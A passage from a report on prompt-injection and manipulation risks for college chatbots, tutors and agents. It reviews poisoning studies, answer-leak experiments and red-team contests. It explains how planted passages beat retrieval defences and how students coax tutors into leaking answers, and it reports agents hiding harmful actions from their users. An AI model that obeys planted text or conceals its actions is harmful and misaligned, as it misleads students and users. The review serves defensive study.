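In their MS MARCO test, the knowledge base was larger, with 9,139 genuine passages, and the software fetched a planted passage for only 66% of the questions. The attack succeeded for 61% to 63%. So the models gave the false answer nearly every time they received it, and most of the failed attacks failed at the search stage.

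### When genuine passages contradict the planted one

In the refund example, the model receives two passages that give the date as 14 September and one that gives it as 30 September. That is closer to what a college chatbot would face than five planted passages out of five. It may still be fairly favourable to the chatbot, because Zhang and colleagues found that, for most of 50 ordinary queries from Natural Questions, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer, even with no attack.

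Korn studied conflict directly. He planted one CorruptRAG passage per question in the full Natural Questions knowledge base and had the software fetch ten passages at a time. He kept only questions for which the ten included a genuine source of the right answer, which left 921. GPT-5 mini wrote all the answers, but within four different designs:

- The standard design gives the model all ten passages in one go.
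- An agent can search again with different words and look for confirmation.
- In a debate, a separate model call answers from each passage, the calls see one another's answers and revise their own, and a final call settles on a result.
- In the recursive design, the model writes code to look through everything the knowledge base holds on the topic.

Without an attack, both designs answered about 92% of questions correctly. Of the questions each design got right, the planted passage changed the answer to 81.9% in the standard design and 24.4% in the recursive one. The genuine passages therefore gave surprisingly little protection in the standard design, which most resembles a simple college chatbot.

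The recursive design processes the text differently but also receives more of it, including more genuine passages, which makes the gap between the designs less clear as evidence about reasoning. Korn counts the extra text as part of the design. The debate gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even with no planted text, although he notes that his version differed from the original. He is the sole author of this preprint, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. Still, it used a newer model than the other studies, and the test was harder for the attacker.

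Adding genuine text helps against some attacks much more than others. When Zhang and colleagues tried this defence on Natural Questions, the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage fell from 69% to 14%, but the rates for CorruptRAG's two versions fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. Repeated genuine text can outweigh a bare false claim, but it works less well against a passage that describes the other sources as out of date.

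College deadlines change every year and old pages stay online, so a good chatbot has to prefer a recent correction to three outdated pages. An attacker can exploit this preference by presenting a false date as a correction.

The number of passages fetched also affects how often planted text succeeds, though findings differ on how much. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) used PoisonedRAG texts and had the software fetch 50 passages. One planted passage per question never succeeded, while five succeeded 66% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptRAG did about equally well whether the software fetched five passages or 30. The type of text is again the most likely explanation, but the two teams also used different models and set-ups.

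### Filtering the fetched passages

Some defences inspect the retrieved passages and remove suspicious ones before the model writes its answer. Looking for commands doesn't work against CorruptRAG. Zhang and colleagues tested a model-based detector that caught 95% of planted commands but only 10% of CorruptRAG passages, and it wrongly flagged 20% of genuine passages. A warning in the prompt also made almost no difference against CorruptRAG.

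Edemacu and colleagues look for a different sign. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025), a small model first drafts an answer from each fetched passage on its own. The software then computes how densely the passage is packed with words related to the question and that draft:

$$\text{density}(d) = \frac{\text{occurrences in } d \text{ of words related to the question or draft answer}}{\text{number of different words in } d}$$

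The filter by Edemacu and colleagues discards passages with a density above a threshold. PoisonedRAG texts tend to score high because they have to resemble the question and support the attacker's answer in very few words. Edemacu and colleagues report accuracy close to that of a system under no attack, but note that a loose threshold lets planted texts through and a strict one removes legitimate ones. Their second version combines several measures in a trained classifier to make choosing a threshold easier. Both versions assume PoisonedRAG's attacker, who doesn't write texts to evade the filter.

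The strict setting is a particular concern for a college because it could delete honest FAQ entries, which repeat the question and answer it in a sentence. An entry with 20 such occurrences among 25 different words would have a density of 0.8, while a long policy page with 40 occurrences among 200 different words would have a density of 0.2. A filter with a threshold between the two would delete the FAQ entry, even though it is the clearest statement of the deadline on the college's website. The benchmark collections consist of encyclopaedia and web passages, so they give little idea of how often this would happen.

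Munir and colleagues combine three checks. The first uses a second similarity model to group the fetched passages and keeps only the largest group. The second discards passages whose opening words closely match the question, which is again how many FAQ entries begin. The third asks a language model whether each passage contradicts what it already knows. With 50 passages fetched and GPT-3.5 Turbo writing the answers, the recommended set-up gave these results against PoisonedRAG:

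| Collection | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with TRIS | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, attack and TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

These are good results against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Munir and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows about it and rephrases the planted text to avoid the second check. On Natural Questions, this attack succeeded 32% of the time with the first two checks and 15% with all three. The third check added 16 to 19 seconds per question, which is a long wait in an enquiry chat. Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who also know which similarity model the first check uses or where its thresholds lie, and they call this the most important remaining gap in their evaluation.

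Two further details count against using the defence in a typical college tool. First, it was unstable when the software fetched only five passages, with attacks succeeding 85% to 93% of the time and correct answers falling to between 9% and 17%. It was stable with ten or more. Second, the third check depends on what the model learned in training, which won't include this year's refund deadline. In a test of ten questions about events after the model's training ended, this check abstained every time, so it removed no honest passages but gave no protection. The first two checks still removed every planted passage in that test.

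### Checking agreement and origin

Another approach is to look for agreement. RobustRAG, an earlier system that Munir and colleagues re-tested, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the keywords that enough of the answers share. One planted passage can spoil only one answer. RobustRAG's mathematical guarantee holds as long as the number of corrupted passages stays below a limit.

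RobustRAG also makes answers less accurate. In the re-test's main comparison, it cut attack success on HotpotQA to 1% but answered only 5% of the questions correctly. Many HotpotQA questions need facts from two passages, which RobustRAG can't combine because it answers from each passage separately. In a smaller test with a better threshold and only 30 questions, attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time and 66.7% of answers were correct. On Natural Questions, the same setting gave 6.7% attack success and 36.7% correct answers. RobustRAG also needed 31 to 36 model calls per question. These figures are rough, because Munir and colleagues used a simplified version of RobustRAG and couldn't explain why the small and large tests disagreed so much. They also didn't test it against an attacker who adapts to the defense.

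In the refund example, an agreement check would probably return 14 September, because it is the only date that appears in two passages. If the registrar's page were the only genuine source for the deadline, the check would find one genuine date and one false one, and agreement couldn't show which was correct.

Some defences instead treat agreement between passages as a warning sign. *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for a tight group of similar passages, since several planted texts about one question tend to resemble one another. In 862 of 900 cases, all the planted passages that the software fetched fell into a single group. A single planted passage can't form a group, and the number of planted passages can also matter for other kinds of detector. The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which traces the words that most influence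 the answer, caught 88% of attacks when all five fetched passages were planted and 10% when one of the five was.

With five planted passages in each attack, that detector's false alarm rate rose from 13% when the software fetched five passages to 58% with ten and 85% with 20, while the time per question rose from about 4 seconds to 50. A college that fetched more passages to make another defence stable could therefore make this detector unusable.

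Few researchers have tested defences that check where a document came from. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 studies in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and counted 42 attacks that mainly work by poisoning the document store, but only four defences that mainly act there, for instance by recording each document's origin. The other defences act after the planted text is in the store. Origin checks look more promising for a college than for a chatbot built on Wikipedia, because a college can usually find out which office owns a page and can control who may add documents. But the surveyed experiments don't measure how well these checks would work on a campus.

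### How far a college resembles the laboratory

No published experiment seems to have planted documents in a real or realistic campus knowledge base. The success rates above come from experiments that used encyclopaedia articles and general web pages, and how well they apply to a college depends on a few assumptions.

The biggest assumption is that the attacker can add a document at all. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether any particular system would allow it. *Battling Botpoop using GenAI for Higher Education* (2024) describes a real course chatbot whose developers chose its contents: lecture notes, programming notebooks, textbooks and, each week, homework exercises with solutions. A student or stranger couldn't add a page directly, but would have to alter a source file or persuade a member of staff to include one.

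Other sources are easier to write to. If a tutor's index includes the course forum, every enrolled student can add text to it, although posts usually show the author's name. Shared drives are harder to judge, because one folder with loose permissions can let a whole department, or anyone with the link, edit a file that looks official. An index built by crawling the college's website is the most open, since even outsiders can add text by hijacking a neglected page. The false text has to stay up until the next crawl to enter the index, but it may then remain there until the page is crawled again, even if someone corrects the page sooner.

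The attacker must also predict the question a student will ask. This is fairly realistic for an enquiry chatbot, because students ask about refunds, deadlines and fees every term and the college publishes the correct answers. It is less realistic for a course tutor, because students ask it more varied questions.

Predicting a question's exact wording is harder, but the attacker may not need to predict it. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after planting five passages, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Newer attacks don't assume the attacker knows the wording. *InceptionRAG* (2026) relies on the informative words that different versions of a question are likely to share. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 attack studies aimed at a broad effect, such as changing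 the answers to a whole family of future questions or extracting unknown records, but only two of the 56 defence studies addressed such aims.

Planted text may face more obstacles in real software than in the simplest experiments. Splitting a page into passages can separate a false claim from the text that would get it retrieved, and some software uses a second program to re-rank the results. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) identifies both steps as obstacles to planted text and presents an attack designed to overcome them. The steps are useful, but a college shouldn't rely on them as a defence.

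A model's own knowledge, however, may make attacks harder in the laboratory than on a campus. Most benchmark questions concern public facts that a model may have learned in training, and *One Shot Dominance* lists that knowledge as one of the obstacles an attacker must overcome. A model has no such knowledge of a college's new refund deadline or payment address.

The reported success rates could exaggerate the danger, however, because Zou and colleagues and *One Shot Dominance* both count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply. A chatbot that gave both the correct date and the false one, and told the student to check with the registrar, would count as fooled. Zou and colleagues compared this method with human judgement and found similar totals, but in their main experiment the model seldom had a second answer to mention. A hedged reply seems more likely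 when genuine passages disagree with the planted one, and it would do a student much less harm than a confident wrong date.

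## Experiments on tutors, chatbots and agents

Students usually submit an essay only once, but with a chatbot they can see the reply immediately, change their wording and try again. The success rate of a single attempt therefore understates what a persistent user can achieve.

Brinnae Bent, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at Duke University, has her students try to talk a chatbot into giving them an A. She has told the chatbot not to give A's, and the grade it finally awards is their real grade for the assignment. In an interview published by OpenAI, whose GPT-4o mini runs the chatbot, Bent describes how a student might ask for an A, get 75, push again and get 78. Some students said they had worked hard, and others tried technical tricks. The interview gives no success rates, so the exercise only illustrates how persistence can raise a grade.

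### One per cent, a hundred times

The theory section gave a formula for the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts. If each attempt works 1% of the time and a user makes 100 of them, the chance is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 1 - 0.366 = 0.634$$

or about 63%. On these assumptions, a tutor that withstands 99 attempts out of 100 will probably give in to anyone willing to spend an afternoon on it.

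Independence means that every attempt has the same 1% chance of success, whatever happened before. If this doesn't hold, the formula can overestimate or underestimate how often users succeed. Suppose attempts to manipulate a tutor work 10% of the time on one exercise in ten and never on the other nine. The average is still 1% per attempt. But after 100 attempts on each exercise, a user has almost certainly succeeded on the weak one and on none of the others, so the success rate is about 10% instead of the 63% the formula predicts. But people also learn from refusals, and a user whose chance rises from 1% on the first attempt to 5% on the twentieth will do better than the formula predicts.

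The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen to 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The most likely reason it rose more slowly is that some tasks were easy to attack and others were very hard.

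### Students who want only the answer

Colleges have a good reason to want tutors that withhold answers. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary-school students. An unrestricted chatbot raised the students' scores during practice but lowered them in a later exam taken without it. A version that guided students with questions also raised practice scores, but did not lower exam scores.

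*SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) reports that some students tried to get round such limits by rewording forbidden requests or dodging the tutor's prompts to reflect on the problem.

*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested tutors with simulated students. Each tutor received a maths word problem, its solution and an instruction to guide the student without revealing the final answer. The student was either a fixed set of hand-written messages or a second language model. A conversation counted as a leak if a third model judged that the tutor had disclosed the answer at any point. The table shows the share of conversations that leaked across 240 problems.

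| Tutor model | Untrained model as student | Hand-written messages | Trained attacker | Trained attacker, tutor reasons before replying | Trained attacker, second model checks replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 40% | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 75% | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4% | 46% | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Not tested | Not tested | 80% | 8% | 8% |
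| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 4.58% | Not tested | Not tested |

The leak rates in the first column are low because the untrained model playing a cheating student often did the homework itself. With Qwen2.5-32B as tutor, the simulated student worked out the answer in 75% of conversations, often by following the tutor's hints. Zhao and colleagues so trained a model to keep pressing the tutor for the answer, and the same tutor's leak rate rose from 4% to 70%. A vendor who tested a tutor with an off-the-shelf model as the student could publish the 4% figure without meaning to mislead.

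Success also depended on the kind of pressure. Blunt demands made Llama-3.1-8B reveal the answer only 11% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B only 6%. Made-up reasons why revealing the answer would be good teaching worked 51% of the time on Llama and 71% on Qwen. Emotional appeals were the weakest method on average, though they succeeded in 47% of conversations across six tutors. Three of the six were models that other researchers had trained specifically to teach, and these revealed the answer to the trained attacker 70% to 83% of the time.

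GPT-5's result is probably the most relevant one for a college that buys a commercial tutor. It leaked the answer in 11 of 240 conversations (4.58%). This count slightly understates the problem, because the researchers didn't count a conversation in which GPT-5 gave the student a narrow range of whole numbers containing the answer, such as between 9 and 11.

Both defences worked well on most of the maths tutors, but programming tutors were harder to protect. Qwen2.5-7B leaked 88% of the time on programming tasks, and still leaked 41% of the time when it reasoned first. In many of these conversations, the tutor moved from hints to fragments of code, then joined them into a working program.

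Zhao and colleagues left the quality of the hints to future work, so a tutor that answered every message with only encouragement would have scored perfectly on this test.

### Answers in instalments

A tutor that starts fresh each session can also give away an answer in pieces. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) tested this with two small open models and 60 four-step arithmetic problems. Scripted students asked for the final answer under a pretext, asked for one intermediate step per session, or asked for a full solution to a "practice" problem that was the assigned problem with different numbers.

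| Request | No check | Check each reply for the final answer | Track what the tutor reveals within a session | Track it across all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, under a pretext | 67% and 75% | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| One step per session | 43% and 100% | 9% and 21% | 6% and 7% | 6% and 7% |
| Renumbered practice problem | 58% and 100% | 58% and 100% | 58% and 100% | 8% and 18% |

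Each cell gives the leak rates for the two tutors. The practice problem got past the simpler checks because the tutor's reply contained none of the assigned problem's numbers. The last column shows the results for the researchers' own defence, which keeps a record for each student and compares the structure of solutions instead of their numbers. Scripted honest students still finished 98% of the problems with this defence in place.

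It is debatable whether the practice problem is an attack. Many teachers would be pleased if a student asked for a worked example and then applied the method, and Pisan's tutor lists this among the kinds of help it can give. If a college agrees, the last row shows a tutor working as intended, and blocking those requests would deprive students of useful help.

Muttineni and colleagues also ran a simulation of 3,000 problems, which shows how a small error rate adds up over repeated attempts. Their matcher failed to recognise 2% of renumbered problems. Over twelve sessions, that rate gives a student about a 22% chance of at least one miss, and 27.1% of these attacks succeeded in the simulation. Making the matcher stricter after each refusal cut the success rate to 10.6%, but even the stricter matcher does not help against a student with a second account.

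### What a stricter tutor costs

A filter that blocks more attacks will often block more legitimate questions. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, Maiorano (2026) measured how often filters blocked each, using 369 synthetic attempts to extract solutions from a programming tutor and 111 synthetic examples of ordinary student questions. He compared his own filter with Meta's Prompt Guard and with NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to check each message.

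| Filter | Attacks that got past | Honest questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's own | 46.34% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 38.48% | 3.60% |
| NeMo Guardrails, standard setting | 0% | 16.22% |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive setting | 2.44% | 0% |

Maiorano presents this as a trade-off between security, usability and speed, and argues for his own filter because it takes 2.5 milliseconds. But the last row shows almost no loss of security or usability, though it requires more time and money. The standard setting took about 1.5 seconds per question and cost roughly one US cent, and the permissive one was about 0.2 seconds slower. Maiorano rates that delay unacceptable for a tutor, but a student who has been stuck on a bug for an hour might not mind it.

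The test used only 111 honest questions, so a filter that blocked none of them could still wrongly block up to about 2.7% of honest questions in general. His own filter missed 73.5% of attacks in Portuguese but only 25.1% in English, which matters at any college where students write in several languages.

The model provider's own safety system rejected 71 of the 171 attacks that Maiorano's filter missed, and the tutor, running on GPT-4.1, refused or redirected the other 100. Maiorano checked for leaked solutions with simple pattern matching, which may have missed subtle leaks, but it seems clear that the 46% overstates how many students would have obtained a solution.

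The tutor Pisan built for two data structures courses was both too strict and too lenient in its first round of tests. Ordinary code uses the student's record, and nothing the student types, to decide how much help the tutor may give, and a separate model checks risky replies. In those tests, the checker sent back 43% of replies to honest requests for help, yet under pressure the tutor stayed within its limit only about 77% of the time.

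The tutor invented citations because its instructions emphasized citing course material, and the limit on help was too low for students who had shown it their broken code. After several rounds of fixes, the checker sent back no honest help and the tutor stayed within its limit every time. So at least some of the drawbacks of a strict tutor come from poor tuning, which a developer can correct. But each round used only about two dozen scripted messages, and Pisan was adjusting the tutor to pass those tests. Even if the messages had been new, zero failures in 24 would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 12%.

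Real students may dislike a tutor that works as intended. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), a randomised trial with 132 programming students, participants gave their lowest ratings to a tutor that questioned them Socratically and had full information about their work. They felt it gave them less support in completing the tasks. These opinions matter because students who find the official tutor tiresome can switch to another chatbot, though the ratings may not reflect how much students learned. Pisan cites *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025), a study of 885 students, as early evidence that students bypass limits they find excessive.

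### Public contests against agents

The broadest evidence on agents comes from contests that pay people to attack them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a screen. In each scenario, an attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent do something harmful. In most scenarios, the attack counted only if the agent's final message also gave the user no sign of it.

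Attackers' success rates ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at these rates, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger emailing a college would have neither advantage. That is a fair point about ordinary attackers, but the rates could also be too low, because they average experts with beginners and leave out attacks that did the damage but left a clue. The researchers' breakdown suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and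 concealed it in roughly half of those.

One clear advantage of a robust model is that attacks that succeed on weaker models may not work on it. When the researchers re-ran a selection of successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Practising on a free model at home looked promising for a student facing an AI grader built on a small open model, but it would be much less useful against an agent built on a model like Claude Opus 4.5.

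*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger contest that also compared direct and indirect attacks, with about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, which supports the common view that text planted in a document is harder to resist than text typed by a user. These percentages must count something other than raw attempts, because the contest's roughly 62,000 successes are only 3.4% of 1.8 million. A selected set of strong attacks succeeded nearly every time within ten queries against most of the models tested.

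Some of Dziemian's co-authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so they had an interest in the results. But the contest hid the models' names from the attackers, which makes its ranking more trustworthy than most.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers also publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a new model's testing. Anthropic's are the most detailed of those available for this report. The Opus 4.5 figures in the table come from Anthropic's account of its browser defences, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat's report on that model's card, and the rest from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

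| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Web browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks; 1.4% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 | 78.6%; 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
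| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | Not stated | 0% of 129 scenarios |

The two middle settings use the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Attacks never succeeded in one setting and usually succeeded in the other, so a single figure for the model would mean very little. A college needs the figure for the setting its agent will work in. An agent that fills in LMS forms by clicking through pages is closer to the screen test than to the coding test.

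The progress up to Claude Opus 5 looks real. According to Anthropic's system card, the model's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 in this group of tests was in resistance to prompt injection. But The Decoder's headline goes too far, because attackers with 15 attempts beat the model 2% of the time in Gray Swan's test, and Anthropic chose the 129 browser scenarios itself.

Other developers' results are hard to compare with these. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives one score, for known attacks on the connectors that link the model to other services. Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic gave results for four settings and, in some of them, for repeated attempts. Each developer chose the tests and ran them on its own product, and a buyer who looked only for alarming numbers would penalize the developer that published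 the most.

### Attackers who know the defence

Fixed tests have a further weakness because their attacks were written before the defence was. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) examined published defences that had looked strong on such tests and found that most failed against adaptive attackers. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as showing that some of these defences had reported a 0% success rate for attackers. The work also included another public contest, with ten models and five defences, in which an attack counted only if the agent also finished the job its user had asked for, which would have left the user little reason to look further.

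Defenders can argue that imperfect safeguards are still worth having. Pisan makes this argument for tutors. Because a determined student can always retype the problem into another chatbot, he aims to make the guarded tutor the easiest option and doesn't claim that it is leak-proof. For agents, the argument is that safeguards force attackers to make more attempts. Anthropic's browser safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, which would raise the average number of attempts per success from about 12 to about 71 if attempts were independent.

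How much that helps depends on the effort and risk involved in a failed attempt. Seventy-odd messages from one student's account leave a record that staff can read, and most students would give up long before sending that many. An outsider can send seventy emails with almost no effort or risk. An attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the same system risks even less, because the college sees only the version that works.

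### An agent that reads student mail or edits the LMS

One of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios would fit a college office almost unchanged, although they don't list education among their settings. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. One message, disguised as marketing, makes the assistant mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal to the user. In an advising office, the missing email could be a student's request for an extension or a warning about financial aid.

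Email is a realistic way to attack an agent, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot has shown, and an outsider can try it repeatedly. If 50 hostile messages each had the contest's 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 22%. If each had an 8.5% chance, it would be 99%. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that the risk depends heavily on which model the vendor has chosen. Few offices would accept even a 22% risk for an agent that can forward student records.

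In an LMS, the attacker is more likely to be an enrolled student whose name is on every submission and forum post, which limits how often anyone will try. But the contest's harmful actions all resembled the work the agent was already doing, and an LMS has many actions like that. If an agent routinely enters marks and manages deadlines, a changed mark or a reopened deadline looks much like any other entry in its log. Designs that isolate untrusted text can stop a forum post from triggering such an action, but they can't protect a mark that depends on the submission itself.

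## Measurements of manipulation in real use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers wrote the attacks themselves or paid other people to try. Measuring how often people attempt manipulation for their own reasons requires examining documents that weren't written for an experiment. One large study used job applications, which resemble college applications in that the applicant writes the file, software often reads it first, and there are more applicants than places.

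### One résumé in a hundred

The résumé study by Zhang and colleagues, which defines prompt injection broadly, used two sets of résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruitment software. The first contains 83,277 résumés from a system that matches applicants to jobs, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The second contains 113,405 from several employers' application systems, dated July 2019 to December 2025.

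The researchers' detector flagged 2,030 of these 196,682 résumés for hidden injections. The rate was 1.19% in the first dataset and 0.91% in the second.

Of the flagged résumés, 90.5% in the first dataset and 95.7% in the second contained no command to a model. Most often the applicant had hidden a list of skills. Others hid invented experience, a certificate, or the job advertisement's requirements, copied word for word. These percentages suggest that about 140 of the 196,682 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained a hidden command. None contained the machine-optimised strings that appear in much academic work.

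Most experiments on AI graders tested commands, so they provide the least evidence about the method real applicants use most, which is hiding skills in their résumés. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer this method because recruitment software often sorts a résumé into fields and matches keywords before a model judges it. The software puts a hidden skill in the skills field but may discard a command. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with what applicants hid.

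### Two ways to find text that people can't see

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for hidden text. The cheaper one starts with ordinary code that checks every piece of text in the PDF for the size of its letters, how close their colour is to the background, and whether the text is visible when the page is rendered. Only about 2% of résumés fail any of these checks. A language model then reads only the suspicious excerpts and judges whether somebody hid them on purpose or they are accidents, such as the remains of a watermark.

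The other detector compares an image of each page, which is what a recruiter would see, with all the text extracted from the file. A model that can read images lists any text missing from the image and judges whether the omission looks deliberate. This can catch hiding methods that nobody wrote a rule for, but the model sometimes labels visible text as hidden, especially in long documents.

To validate the detectors, the researchers ran both on the matching system's résumés and checked samples by hand. Both detectors returned a result for 62,029 files.

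| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real injections among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image comparison flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these counts, the share of the rule-based detector's flags that were correct is about

$$\frac{517 \times 1.00 + 276 \times 0.60}{517 + 276} \approx 86\%$$

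The same calculation gives about 93% for the image comparison. But that method took 25 seconds and cost 1.3 US cents per résumé, while the rule-based detector took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent. The researchers therefore used the rule-based detector for the full count, so the 1% figure depends only on its results.

The detector may have missed some injections, but it also raised false alarms, so that figure isn't quite the conservative lower bound they call it. If 14% of the 2,030 flags are wrong, the rate falls to about 0.9%.

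The detectors could have missed more manipulated files than they wrongly flagged. Finding nothing in 100 unflagged files is consistent with manipulation in up to about 3% of such files, and 3% of 61,151 is roughly twice the number of files that either detector flagged. A true manipulation rate of 4% would be compatible with this check, though nothing in the study suggests a rate that high.

General-purpose injection detectors did badly on the same material. The researchers tried three on 10,000 résumés that included 100 known injections. Two found 7 and 5 of the injections. The third found 87, but fewer than one in 100 of its alarms were correct, about the same rate as flagging every file. Both of the new detectors had already caught all the known injections, so the test can't fairly compare them with the general-purpose ones. It does show that a filter that only reads the words will miss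 most of what applicants do, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other.

### Did ChatGPT change anything?

The older dataset covers the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. From late 2019 to late 2023, the detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés. The rate jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, then dropped back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the newer dataset, the rate fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

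So the rate at the end of the period was about the same as it had been before most employers used language models. Applicants in 2019 were already hiding keywords, presumably to get past older keyword-matching software. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the jump in 2024 and that fear of getting caught caused the decline, but they acknowledge that both explanations are guesses.

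A Duke University news article about the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), gives a different impression. It reports that "the numbers rose sevenfold" between July 2024 and November 2025, which probably refers to the estimated number of manipulated résumés passing through hireEZ's system each month. If that number rose sevenfold while the share of résumés that were manipulated fell by a third, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Recruiters would notice the extra résumés, but they aren't evidence that applicants became more dishonest.

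No group of people clearly stood out either. Rates were slightly higher for people with a master's degree than for those with a bachelor's (1.26% versus 1.07% in the newer dataset). They were lowest for people with doctorates, but that figure is based on seven résumés.

### Whether any of it worked

The study can't show that any injection changed a hiring decision. The résumés came without any record of what happened to the applicants, and the researchers didn't test the injections on live systems, to avoid harming real people. One of them, Neil Gong, says in Kingery's article that a few years ago such attacks "would have been completely effective", a claim the study neither supports nor contradicts. According to the same article, people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions.

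Some of the applicants may also be innocent. Tianlong Chen, another of the researchers, told Kingery that people may have used templates that already contained hidden text. Hidden keywords in a college application could have the same origin, so finding them doesn't prove intent.

The count also leaves out visible manipulation, such as a single sentence of self-praise, which moved candidates up the ranking in the experiment with DeepSeek.

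### Commands on the open web

Enquiry chatbots and agents read web pages, where people can plant commands to manipulate them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injected commands and found 31,206 matches. The researchers reviewed the matches in groups and individually, and confirmed 15,387 real injections. About half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

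That total slightly overstates how common injections are, because 3,312 of the instances came from two specialist search services that the researchers had queried for these exact phrases. The general crawl, the fairer sample, contained injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Even when only commands are counted, the résumés were nearly 90 times as likely as those pages to contain one.

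In the general crawl, website operators had written 81% of the injections, people who posted material such as job adverts had written 18%, and visitors leaving comments had written 2%. The most common purpose, with 8,894 instances, was to disrupt whatever AI program was reading the page, for instance by making it produce gibberish. Another 4,093 were meant to stop programs from reusing the content, 3,096 to make bots reveal themselves, 1,521 to promote a product, a source or a person, and 13 to extract secrets. Some instances had more than one purpose.

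This looks much more like website owners fending off automated scrapers than strangers trying to mislead students. It could still affect a college, because a chatbot that reads such a page for a legitimate purpose gets the same hostile instruction as a scraper.

About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code. Including those hidden by the page's styling, 87% were invisible to human visitors. Injections also tend to persist. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies and found that about two-thirds of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already had an injection then.

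### What models did with the web injections

To test whether these injections worked, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing 100 of them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| Format the model received | Runs in which it obeyed the injection | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
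| The page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

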